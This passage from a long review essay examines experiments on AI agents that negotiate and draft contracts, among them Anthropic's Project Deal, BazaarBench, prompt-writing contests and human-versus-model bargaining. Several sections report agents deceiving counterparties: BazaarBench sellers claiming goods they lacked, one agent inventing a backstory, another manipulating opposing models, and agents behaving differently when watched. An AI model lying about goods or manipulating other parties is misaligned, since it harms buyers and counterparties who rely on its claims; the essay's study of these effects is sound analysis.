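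These are raw averages over different goods. Items ranged from bags of ping-pong balls to a snowboard, and a few more expensive items among the 93 deals would raise their average even if nobody bargained badly. In the regression, which adjusts for differences between the goods, having Haiku as the buyer cost $2.45, less than half of the $5.55 gap in the table. The figures don't justify dgallitelli's reading of the whole gap as the strong model exploiting the weak one.

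In the table, Opus sellers received $4.49 more than Haiku sellers when the buyer had Haiku, but 21 cents less when the buyer had Opus. If the mix of goods was similar across the four rows, Opus's whole advantage as a seller came from buyers who had Haiku. That would be exploitation in the sense that Jiaxin Pei had in mind, which is different from being a better seller to everyone. Anthropic's regression could not detect this difference because it assumes that an Opus seller adds the same amount to the price whoever is buying. Adding a term for the combination of an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer would test the idea with data that the company already has.

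### The trades that never closed

All the price estimates come from completed sales, which were not a random sample of the listings. Only about a third of the listings in the mixed markets sold. The paired test relies on even fewer items. About half of the 575 items should have had an owner whose model changed between the two mixed markets, and only 44 of those sold both times. The $3.64 figure therefore describes goods that were easy enough for both models to sell.

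Anthropic warns that its estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. For example, an Opus agent might offer a lamp to five people and find one who badly wants it, while a Haiku agent sells it to the first person who replies. The Opus agent would get more money even if it were no better at haggling. The lamp's owner has no reason to care whether the extra money came from finding a better buyer or from haggling, but a firm with only one possible supplier does, because it can get better terms only by haggling.

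### Did the people with weaker agents notice?

Anthropic reports that people represented by Haiku did worse and didn't seem to notice, which The Decoder covered in *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The claim comes from a survey that 61 of the 69 participants started and 52 finished. They saw the results from all four markets without knowing which models had produced them or which market counted.

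They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 means balanced. The averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* misread a score of four as a sign that the agents struggled to get good deals.

The near-identical averages may also be weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic's description doesn't specify whether the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller or for the participant and the other person. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller, a Haiku user might answer 3 because she thought she had overpaid for a bike, and 5 because she thought she had sold her lamp too cheaply. Her average would be 4, even though she had noticed both losses. If the ends stood for "me" and "the other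 person", these answers would not cancel out, and the result would be much more convincing.

Satisfaction with individual deals is easier to interpret. Opus users rated their satisfaction 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale, with a p-value of 0.378. This implies a margin of error of about half a point either way, so Opus users may have been no happier, or up to about 0.7 points happier.

Participants also ranked their results in the four markets from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher. Anthropic used a sign test, which gives the chance that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. That chance is about 35 percent, so the ranking doesn't show that people preferred the Opus result.

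The survey doesn't show that the participants were indifferent either. Of the 28 people, 17 preferred the Opus result, and at least 20 would have had to for the preference to be statistically significant. If 61 percent of people in general preferred it, the same share as here, a survey of this size would detect the preference only about one time in six. It would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a preference only if more than three quarters of people shared it. The data are compatible with a true share from about 41 to 78 percent.

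People may also have noticed a bad price and not minded it. Someone might see that the Haiku agent had overpaid by a few dollars and still rank that market first because she got the keyboard she wanted there. To test this directly, researchers could tell people that one of their agents had been weaker and ask them to guess which. The survey found no sign that people noticed, but it was small enough that it could have detected only a strong effect.

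The worry behind the claim is still reasonable, because these participants could compare four outcomes side by side, while people in real markets see only one. Somebody who sells a bike for $38 will not usually learn that another agent would have got $65 for it. But people in real markets also live with their purchases and hear what their friends paid, whereas none of the Haiku users in this experiment took home what their agent had bought.

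### Instructions that seemed to make no difference

Some participants asked for a friendly approach and others for a tough one. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Claude put about 41 percent of them in that group, according to dgallitelli.

None of the estimated effects was statistically significant. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43), and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more (p = 0.778). Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference fell to 95 cents (p = 0.275).

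The trial is weaker evidence about instructions than about models, so Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more is too strong, as is dgallitelli's description of prompt engineering as a placebo. The trial assigned models at random, but people chose their own instructions, so comparing instructions means comparing different people with different belongings. That comparison is also much less precise than the one between models. The figures for aggressive buyers imply a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so the study would probably have missed a saving as large as the one from Opus. The estimated effect of instructions on the chance of a sale, 5.2 points, is not far below the 6.6 points for Opus.

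Adjusting for asking prices may remove much of the effect that the analysis is meant to measure, because opening high is one of the main things a tough negotiator does, and in the tournaments it went with higher final prices. But without the adjustment, aggressive sellers would get credit for owning more valuable things, so neither version settles the question. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in tension with that of Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompts did affect how their agents performed.

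Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment, is better evidence that the model matters more than the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and their Claude agents traded the books. Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times, varying the models and instructions itself so that the owners' choices could not skew the result. The model again made more difference to how well agents negotiated. It is unclear how far this extends to other instructions, because the result depends on which models and instructions are compared.

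Project Swap also measured how well agents knew the preferences of the people they represented. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked whether the agent would rank them in the same order after a five-minute chat with that person. Agents matched their principals on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals, and less because they traded poorly. For personal goods, then, a longer interview might help people more than a better model would.

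### Friendly colleagues and bare prices

The participants in Project Deal were colleagues who would see each other again. One told Claude that he wanted people to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive. Firms bargaining with strangers would have stronger reasons to press an advantage, so a better model might have a larger effect there. The effect might be close to zero in much of ordinary retail, because most online shops have fixed prices. For this reason, Practical Ecommerce doubts that sellers with better agents would earn significantly more.

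Both models also came from one provider, which makes the comparison cleaner because they probably had similar training. But Liang and Xu say the Project Deal result does not carry over when the two sides use models from different companies, since flagship models from three providers divided the gains very unevenly in their own tests. Comparing two models also tests only one capability gap, regardless of how many items they sell.

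The deals covered little more than an item and a price. Agents did not negotiate warranties, return policies or what would happen if the goods were faulty, so a stronger agent had no clause to exploit. The nearest equivalent to an exploitable clause in a second-hand market is a false description. One agent invented a story about moving into a new home while arranging for somebody to spend a day with a colleague's dog. That was harmless, but an agent that invents details about a laptop's battery could cost the buyer money after the price is settled.

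*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market to study this kind of problem. Its software records what each seller owns and its condition, then compares that record with what the agents claim. In each of three markets, 100 agents traded for 30 simulated days. The researchers then copied each market repeatedly and, in each copy, let one of five models take over the same 20 agents for another week.

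Under ordinary instructions, 15.4 percent of the deals agreed by the tested sellers went through as complete even though the item was missing or in worse condition than the listing claimed. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the figure rose to 33.4 percent. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from goods the sellers had never had. A score based only on price would have rated many of these sales as excellent.

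General ability doesn't clearly explain which models cheated most. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest rate under the exploitative instructions, at 55.5 percent, although its successor, GPT-5.5, was also among the five models. The gains came from lying about goods, not from clauses that buyers misread, so they are evidence of dishonesty more than of superior drafting. They also show how a deal can look fair when it is agreed and still leave one side with nothing. Anthropic did not keep this kind of record in Project Deal, whose participants worked in the same building and could easily have found a colleague who had sold them faulty goods.

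### Automated negotiation in business

Companies that use negotiating software have mostly published results on whether it closes deals and saves money. In the best-known case, Walmart used a system from the startup Pactum. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2022), by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, describes a pilot with 89 suppliers. The system reached agreement with 64 percent of them, against a target of 20 percent. Walmart saved 1.5 percent on average and got more time to pay.

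Some of the article's authors worked at Walmart. The pilot took place before ChatGPT appeared and used an older, more scripted kind of chatbot. The chatbot negotiated with people representing the suppliers, not with another model, and the pilot did not compare it with a more or less capable chatbot. Liang and Xu describe Pactum's current agents as language models, but they cite the company's own website for this and give no results.

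Luminance, a British legal software company, demonstrated a negotiation over contract wording in November 2023. CNBC reported that its system negotiated a confidentiality agreement between Luminance and one of its customers, with people needed only for the signatures. One change cut the agreement's term from six years to three because the longer term was against company policy. Luminance's software acted for both sides, which makes the demonstration a form of self-play. It showed that two agents could agree on a text, but the agents did not differ in capability and nobody scored which side got the better terms.

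The third system, FishBargain, haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Its developers, Kong and colleagues (2025), report in *FishBargain* that thousands of sellers tried it and that it helped them complete more deals. Of the three systems, it is the most similar to Project Deal, since the goods are second-hand and the sellers are ordinary people. But a higher deal rate could come from answering buyers promptly or accepting lower prices, and it doesn't show how the agent would do against a buyer with a stronger model.

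None of the three reports compares results by the capability of the other side's model. Deployed systems also tend to have protections that the experiments leave out. Liang and Xu list approval rules, databases for checking costs, and human sign-off, all of which they excluded to see what the models did unaided. Such checks would stop many of the loss-making contracts that their weakest models signed.

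## Experiments with people who instruct an agent or bargain against one

Participants in Project Deal told Claude what they wanted and then left it to bargain. In other experiments, people write the agent's instructions themselves or negotiate against an agent directly. If every agent runs on the same model, differences in results come from the instructions, so experiments of the first kind show how far a good prompt can substitute for a better model. Experiments of the second kind test whether a more capable model also gets better terms from people, which tournaments between models cannot test.

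### A contest between prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 253 entrants recruited through LinkedIn and negotiation courses. Each entrant wrote a prompt for a bargaining agent, tested it in practice rounds, and submitted a final version that had to work in any role. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The prizes were public recognition, a training programme and a place at a conference.

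In the final, 197 agents bargained with one another in both roles over a used chair, a rental contract and a job, for a total of 38,612 negotiations per exercise and about 116,000 in all. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives a total of more than 180,000 for the version published in 2026. The higher figure probably includes an earlier round over the price of a table.

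Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, gave each prompt two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much it emphasised *warmth* (friendliness and empathy) and one for how much it emphasised *dominance* (firmness in pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

Warm agents reached more deals than colder agents but earned less per deal. In the rental and job exercises, which covered several terms, their higher deal rate earned them more points overall, even though an agent got 500 of a possible 3,500 points when talks failed. Dominant agents earned more per deal, but the two sides together earned less.

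Two of the entries show the range of styles. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well on closing deals, its own gains and joint gains.

These results may depend heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which missed far more feasible deals in *TERMS-Bench* than the newer models did. If the other side hardly ever walks away, warmth can rescue few deals, and the value it loses on each deal may outweigh that benefit. But Zhang and colleagues suspected that friendly messages led even the newer models to concede too much, so warmth would also help by winning concessions. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that Jared Curhan, one of the contest's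 organisers, thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway.

Entrants also chose their own styles, so the contest doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results. People who write warm prompts might also think harder about the other side's interests, and the main analysis adjusted only for dominance. The 157 entrants who took part in both the preliminary round and the final made their agents colder and more dominant on average after seeing their preliminary results. The preliminary round was only about price, so they may have learned the wrong lesson for a rental contract.

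Even so, the gaps between prompts were not just luck, since each agent played 392 negotiations per exercise and the rankings stabilized after about 200. Every agent used the same model, so the instructions must have made the difference. But it is hard to tell a skilled prompt writer from one who happened on a good prompt, because each entrant had only one final prompt.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", had instructions to prepare before making any offer. It worked out its goals, the value of each term, when to walk away and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the contest. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gains, the 93rd for its own gains and the 97th for the impression it left on its opponents. The agent that claimed the most value for itself did so partly by manipulating the opposing model, and its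 opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4 percent.

A stronger model might do much of NegoMate's preparation without being told to. The planning software in *PieArena* did a similar job, and it helped the weaker models far more than the leading models. A good prompt may therefore partly substitute for a good model. If so, prompt quality would matter most to people with weak agents.

The contest included contracts with several terms but scored them at signing. No tenant lived under the lease, so an agent would have gained nothing by slipping a harmful clause into it.

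### Machine fluency

Many of the contest's entrants had studied negotiation, and all of them had time to practise. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, describes an experimental marketplace in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them. The paper compares the results with those of people who negotiated with each other in the same setting.

When agents negotiated for people, the outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. This may be surprising, because a shy person and a confident one haggle differently in person, but a shared model could bargain equally well for both.

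Imas and colleagues had the same agents bargain with different counterparties to find the source of the spread. Suppose Anna's agent sells a desk for about $70 and Ben's agent sells the same desk for about $60, whichever buyers they meet. The difference must then come from the instructions Anna and Ben wrote, not from the buyers. In the experiment, results did depend on who wrote the instructions.

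The gender and personality of the people who wrote the instructions also helped to predict the results, although the agents had no information about either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those found when people bargain with each other. Agents therefore don't simply carry over the advantages that some people have in bargaining, and a person who bargains badly in person might do well through an agent.

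Imas and colleagues use the term *machine fluency* for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what its principal wants. In an invented example, two people each use the same model to sell a desk. Both would accept $60 and need the desk gone by Friday. One writes "get the best price you can", and the agent holds out for $90 until the buyers lose interest and the desk goes unsold. The other writes "start at 90, go as low as 60, and sell by Friday", and the desk sells for $70.

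People varied considerably in machine fluency, and their individual characteristics predicted it. Imas and colleagues see this as a new source of inequality. They write that the person who designs an agent matters "as much as, and often more than, shared information or code". But they didn't compare the effect of good instructions with that of a more capable model, so a principal can't use the result to decide which to invest in.

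Anthropic's trial found no detectable effect from aggressive instructions, which seems to conflict with the findings of Imas and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that participants in the trial didn't write their own prompts. Anthropic wrote competent prompts even for people who would have written muddled ones, which removed much of the variation that Imas and colleagues measured. Anthropic also analyzed only one quality of the instructions, their aggressiveness.

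The prompt-writing contest, by contrast, probably overstates how much the writer's advice matters. Vaccaro and colleagues opened every prompt by telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice. They added this opening because it made agents follow the advice more closely in pilot tests, and they chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it was good at following prompts. The advice would have less effect on an agent with stronger default behaviour and no such opening.

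Researchers could directly compare the influence of the instructions with that of the model by running the same people's instructions through a weak model and a strong one. If the gap between good and bad writers' results shrank with the strong model, better models would help bad writers most. If it grew, better models would add to the inequality that Imas and colleagues describe. A cheap way to start would be to reuse the contest's prompts under other technical settings, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest.

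### People and models in separate groups

Some studies compare people and models without having them play each other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people in the United States trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, while each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. The players took turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all. They received $4 plus their gains from one of their two games, and the average payment was $12.24.

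The researchers then ran the same games, with the same starting values, using groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o, groups of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and groups of a program written for the game. The program is *Bayesian*, meaning it keeps a list of the values the other players might have, with a probability for each. Whenever a player accepts or refuses a trade, the program removes the values that don't fit that choice. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

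In the three-colour version of the game, people achieved 59 percent of the greatest possible gains from trade. GPT-4o did about as well, at 62 percent, and the other model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did worse. The Bayesian program achieved between 74 and 80 percent across the three versions of the game.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals by trading in quite different ways. Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90 cents. The second player wants to buy five blue chips and can offer more or fewer green ones for them.

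| Offer for five blue chips | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 green chips | $1.00 | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| 7 green chips | $2.50 | $1.00 | $3.50 |

Both offers create $3.50. The language models tended to make generous offers like the second, and the other players usually accepted them. The Bayesian program asked for a lot and was often refused. People made offers that looked fairer than the program's, but other people rejected them more often than the models rejected each other's offers.

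A generous model loses little when everybody else in its group is equally generous. If a GPT-4o agent traded with people or with the Bayesian program, they could accept its generous offers and make less generous ones in return. The model might then do much worse than they did, even though the GPT-4o group did as well as the human groups. Qian and colleagues didn't mix the types within a group, so their experiment doesn't show whether this would happen.

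They also tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose trades the rules allowed. Both were smaller and cheaper than the flagship models of their time, so this is better evidence about product tier than about release date.

The business-school exercises in *PieArena* allow a similar comparison for a job offer with several terms. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of students negotiate the offer, and then had each model negotiate it with a copy of itself. The table gives the average joint gain as a percentage of the maximum.

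| Pair | Without planning software | With planning software |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 87.4 | |
| GPT-5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 86.0 |

Without the software, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, and the last three models did significantly worse. Claude Opus 4.5's result is surprising because it came first in the multi-issue tournament. It got a large share from other models, but when two copies of it negotiated with each other, they left a fifth of the possible gains unclaimed. A principal who chose an agent by its tournament rank could get a large share of a smaller total.

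### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

People may also keep their seat at the table and use a model for help. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied this with 243 people who played the chip game, again in groups of three and again for the value of what they gained. (The lead author is Kehang Zhu, who also worked on the study with Qian and is not the Zhu behind *PieArena*.) Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help:

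- An *adviser* suggested a move, and the player decided whether to make it.
- A *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A *delegate* made the move on the player's behalf.

All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had failed to propose valid trades in the earlier experiment. After the researchers gave it more elaborate prompts, groups of these agents outperformed human traders. The improvement came from prompting alone, which strongly supports the idea that instructions can make up for a weak model, at least in a simple game.

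On each turn, players chose privately whether to use the help. When asked which kind of help they preferred, 44 percent picked the adviser and 19 percent the delegate. But only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains.

In all three games, the model's proposals created more joint gain than those people made by themselves, and they were no better when it acted as the delegate. The difference was that players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and returned to the cautious trades that people usually make. Zhu, Thain and colleagues call this the *human filter*. Oversight may also change how the agent behaves, since *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that an agent negotiates differently when its user is present.

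The delegates also raised the gains of people who didn't use them by 21.6 percent. The delegates proposed good trades that nobody would otherwise have suggested, and some of the benefit went to whoever accepted. This is evidence against the idea that strong agents mainly exploit weaker parties, because then the people without delegates should have lost.

This result may not carry over to a negotiation over price alone. Human groups missed about 40 percent of the possible gains in the chip game, so a good proposal could easily help both sides. Everyone in a group also had access to the same model, so the experiment covers cases where one player uses an AI and another chooses not to, but not cases where one player's AI is stronger.

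### People across the table from a model

Schneider and colleagues ran one of the earliest direct experiments in 2023, when a little over 40 people haggled with a language model over a price. Their prices varied widely, which the researchers took as a sign that some people are much better than others at dealing with such systems. This skill seems to matter both when people instruct an agent and when they bargain against one.

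In another part of the prompt-writing contest, people bargained with the entrants' agents. By the time of the 2025 paper, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, and those who finished at least five could win prizes for their average results. Vaccaro and colleagues used the data to check whether people and models rated negotiators similarly. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.54, so agents that made a good impression on other agents tended to make a good impression on people too.

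That is useful, but it doesn't show who got the better terms, which the researchers did not report. They estimated that ranking the agents reliably against people would take at least 100 negotiations per agent. The 1,550 negotiations come to about eight for each of the 197 agents in the final.

*PieArena* offers the best evidence on terms. Zhu and colleagues had business students at an elite American university negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. The students' incentives included course credit, individual feedback and a lottery for money. They presumably knew their opponent was an AI, since both exercises were part of the course.

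| | Property sale | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the main analysis | 68 | 40 |
| Terms | price only | several |
| Student's role | always the seller | recruiter or candidate, at random |
| GPT-5's planning software | on or off, at random | always on |
| Extra coaching just before | no | yes |
| Students' average share | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5's average share | 60.3% | 46.2% |

GPT-5 did better than the students in the property sale, and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. The students did slightly better in the job offer, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Zhu and colleagues conclude that a leading model negotiates at least as well as trained negotiators.

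GPT-5's 60 percent may partly reflect its role, because it was always the buyer. Role strongly affected the split in the tournaments, and no students sold the same property to other students. If student buyers also got 60 percent from student sellers, GPT-5 would be no better than the students. A few dozen sessions between students would be enough to check this.

The two exercises differed in almost every respect, as the table shows, so we also can't conclude that coaching helped the students catch up in the job offer. The students did one in class and the other as a take-home assignment, which gave them more time to think. People may also be better at trading concessions across several terms than at holding out on a price, with or without coaching.

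The comparison most relevant to capability comes from the property sale, where students from the same course were randomly assigned to bargain against plain GPT-5 or GPT-5 with planning software. GPT-5's average share was higher with the software, but not significantly (p = 0.21). With only 34 sessions for each version, the comparison could have detected only a large effect. The software also did little for GPT-5 against other models, so one would expect a small effect against people.

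None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a weaker or a stronger model. Vaccaro and colleagues varied the prompts, *PieArena* varied the software, and Zhu, Thain and colleagues varied the kind of help, but in each case the model facing or helping people stayed the same. It is therefore unknown how much more a person loses when bargaining against a flagship model than against a small one. A simple test could use the same web page to connect half of the students to GPT-5 and half to GPT-4o-mini.

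A gap between two models might not predict the results with people. People can recognise an absurd opening price, and they get annoyed, which makes them less willing to concede. They also get tired and want to finish. A tactic might cost GPT-4.1 money but have no effect on a student, or the reverse.

### The cost of an AI label

People may also bargain differently simply because they know the other side is an AI. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) describe the evidence on this as mixed in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. They count *Haggling with a bot* (2026), in which Chen and Huang compared people and language models in negotiations over supply contracts, among the studies that found strong similarities, and an alternating-offers experiment by Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) among those that found important differences.

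In most experiments, an AI opponent differs from a person in both its label and its behaviour. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) separated the two by labelling each opponent on screen as either a human or an AI, although every opponent was a person. The 2,234 participants, all in the United States, played in groups of three.

Each group of three played ten rounds with the same members and had up to two minutes per round to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. Each player's points in one randomly drawn round determined their bonus money. The table gives the averages for groups that contained both labels.

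| | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff per round | £0.725 | £0.879 |
| Included in the final agreement | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| Payoff when included | £0.873 | £0.996 |

Players with the AI label earned about 18 percent less. Worse terms accounted for 71 percent of the gap and exclusion from agreements for the other 29 percent. The gap appeared even when all three players had agreed to the split, and it hardly changed over the ten rounds.

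The opening offers show the same bias. When players with the human label faced one opponent of each kind, they offered an average of 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Players with the AI label offered 3.2 and 2.6 points. Neither group knew its own label, so the players could hardly have been favoring their own kind.

Some groups were told that the AI acted independently and others that it acted on behalf of a human. The gap was 16.0 pence per round when the AI acted independently and 14.8 when it acted for a human. That difference is well within chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people are kinder when a person stands to lose, though the data don't rule out a modest effect. Godazgar and colleagues can't say whether players thought an AI deserved less or merely expected it to accept less.

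The AI label reduces what a principal can expect to gain by sending an agent. At these averages, the agent would have to earn 21 percent more than its principal would under the same label to match what the principal could get in person. The better prices that a stronger model gets from other models might not make up that difference. The loss could be larger with real agents, because the language models in the chip game were quick to accept offers, while the people behind the AI labels could hold out for more.

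The penalty may not apply when only two sides negotiate, because neither can turn to a third player instead. But most of the penalty came from worse terms, not from exclusion, so some of it might well remain. If the business students also gave GPT-5 worse terms than they would have given a classmate, its 60 percent in the property sale understates how well it would do against people who thought it was human.

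## Contests in drafting contracts, and tests for risky clauses

Contract wording is harder to score than a negotiated price, which can be compared with both sides' limits to see who did better. A clause about late delivery may have no effect for years and then determine who pays for a season's losses. Its value depends on later events, the law, and whether the other side understood it. Most of the evidence on wording comes from studies in which a model drafts or reviews a contract with no one negotiating for the other side.

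### Eight small models rewrite one another's contracts

One small study did put models on opposite sides. Kolbeinsson and Kolbeinsson (2025), in *Adversarial Negotiation Dynamics in Generative Language Models*, had them draft a contract for the sale of 100 machines. The paper comes from a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Each match had four steps:

1. The seller's model wrote a very short contract. Its prompt did not ask it to favour the seller.
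2. The buyer's model revised the contract to make it better for the buyer. It could change the existing articles but not add any.
3. The seller's model revised it again for the seller, under the same restriction.
4. The six models that had not taken part each judged whether the result was better for the seller or the buyer.

The contest included six general models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and Phi-3) and two with extra training on legal text (Saul-7B and LawChat-7B). All are open models and very small by current standards. Each pair was matched twice, with the roles swapped, and each matchup was run once, for a total of 56 contracts.

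Sellers won 163 votes and buyers 117, for a total of 280, although six judges reading 56 contracts would cast 336. The paper's description of its method also has the seller making the last revision, while its discussion of limitations has the buyer making it. If the seller revised last, that alone could explain the sellers' lead, but if the buyer did, sellers won despite it.

The lead may also be luck. If all 280 votes were independent, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a hundred. But the judges in each match read the same contract. If they always agreed with each other, the result would amount to about 33 contracts against 23, and chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in four. The actual probability is somewhere between these two figures.

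The judges' question may also have biased the count, because it always listed the seller as answer A and the buyer as answer B, and language models tend to prefer answers in particular positions. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, shuffled the answers in their main experiment for this reason. No lawyer read the contracts to check the votes.

These problems matter less for comparing the models with each other, because they affected every match. Llama-3-8B was the best buyer and Llama-2-7B the best seller. Phi-3 did very well as a seller but won fewer votes as a buyer than any other model. Comparing the two Llama models is the closest the study comes to testing a capability gap, since both come from Meta and are one generation apart. If general ability decided the matches, the newer Llama-3-8B should have led in both roles.

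### Did less constrained models exploit cautious ones?

Llama-3-8B, the best buyer overall, lost to Saul-7B. Kolbeinsson and Kolbeinsson suggest that Llama-3-8B's safety guardrails limited its performance, and conclude that models with fewer constraints can exploit more cautious ones. They advise a buyer facing Saul-7B to use Gemma-7B instead.

A single loss is weak evidence for this. A buyer with an 80 percent chance of winning each match would still lose at least one of seven matches against different sellers about 79 percent of the time. Anyone looking for an explanation afterwards could always find something distinctive about the seller that beat it.

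The study also did not measure caution. It did not count refusals or hedged clauses, or vary a model's safety training while keeping the rest of the model the same. The paper says Saul-7B may have its own safety features for legal work, so it is unclear which of the two models was less constrained. The model described as cautious was also the best buyer of the eight, which would be odd if caution were a handicap.

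"Exploit" is also the wrong word, because the contest measured which model wrote the contract that other small models judged more lopsided. A clause can exploit somebody only if they accept it, and these models had no way to accept or refuse the final text. A model could therefore have cut the price of the machines to almost nothing and won the judges' votes. The judges gave one verdict on each whole contract, and nobody examined the individual clauses for harm.

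A better test of the claim would use two versions of one model that differ only in safety training. Each would draft contracts for the same client many times, against an opponent that could refuse to sign.

### Accidental, openly one-sided and hidden

A clause can be flawed in different ways, and a study of one kind of flaw is poor evidence about another. The table illustrates the different kinds with invented clauses from a contract for the sale of machines.

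| Kind of clause | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | "Disputes will be settled in a suitable way." | Nobody planned it, and it could hurt either side. |
| Openly one-sided | "The seller is not liable for any damage." | The buyer can see the cost and can refuse or ask for a lower price. |
| Hidden | "The buyer will take delivery of machines built to its forecasts." | It reads like a planning rule but turns every forecast into an order. |

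Whether the forecast clause is hidden depends on who reads it, as with the coal mine's clause about other grades. A capability gap might therefore matter more for wording than for price, since even a weak agent can usually tell that 60 is more than 50.

Of the three kinds, only openly one-sided drafting has been tested in a contest between different models. Kolbeinsson and Kolbeinsson ran that contest, with models that were close in size. The studies of accidental clauses had no opponent. The available evidence on hidden clauses is indirect and covers what models expect a contract to contain and how well they find planted flaws.

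### What cheap models write when nobody opposes them

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four inexpensive models write roughly 8,900 separate clauses on 22 subjects, such as termination, liability and privacy. Each prompt targeted one of 34 ways a clause can fail, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday drafting.

A panel of three language models scored every clause on nine qualities, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to end in court or be void). Each clause's final score was the worst of the nine, so that good grammar could not make up for an illegal term. This rule makes sense for a lawyer deciding what to check, but it makes failure rates look high. If each clause had a 3 percent chance of a serious defect on each quality, independently, 24 percent of clauses would fail overall.

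| Model | Ready to use (level 1) | Seriously defective (levels 4 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

Only seven clauses reached level 5. The typical failure was a clause that looked professional but left something out, such as a promise of "industry-standard security measures" with no standard named. (One member of the scoring panel was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite itself, which evidently didn't help its own results. People checked about a tenth of the scores.)

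Many of the defective clauses were also one-sided. Examples include termination clauses that gave one party broad rights to end the contract alone, a blanket waiver ("User waives all legal claims permanently"), and a clause letting the provider change its services at any time. The printed examples of this kind that favour one side nearly always favour the company providing the service. Contracts with consumers were the worst, with 27.2 percent at level 4, against 22.0 percent for contracts between businesses and 19.3 percent for contracts with governments.

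A likely reason is that the models learned from standard terms that companies wrote for themselves. Consistent with this, Kolt (2023) found that GPT-3 did poorly on some questions about pro-consumer provisions in websites' terms of service. If models generally favour suppliers, a customer who asks for a neutral contract may get one that favours the supplier, even if the supplier has no agent. But Narayanan and Singh did not count how often the clauses favoured each party, so the tilt is an impression from examples.

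A court would refuse to enforce some of these clauses, such as a permanent waiver of all claims. They can still do harm, according to experiments reported in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019). A customer who reads that she has given up her right to complain may never ask a lawyer whether that is true.

The study can't show whether better models write safer clauses, because all four models are among their providers' cheaper ones. The large gap between GPT-5.4 Nano and the others might reflect ability, training on legal text, or a style the panel happened to like.

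### What models expect a contract to say

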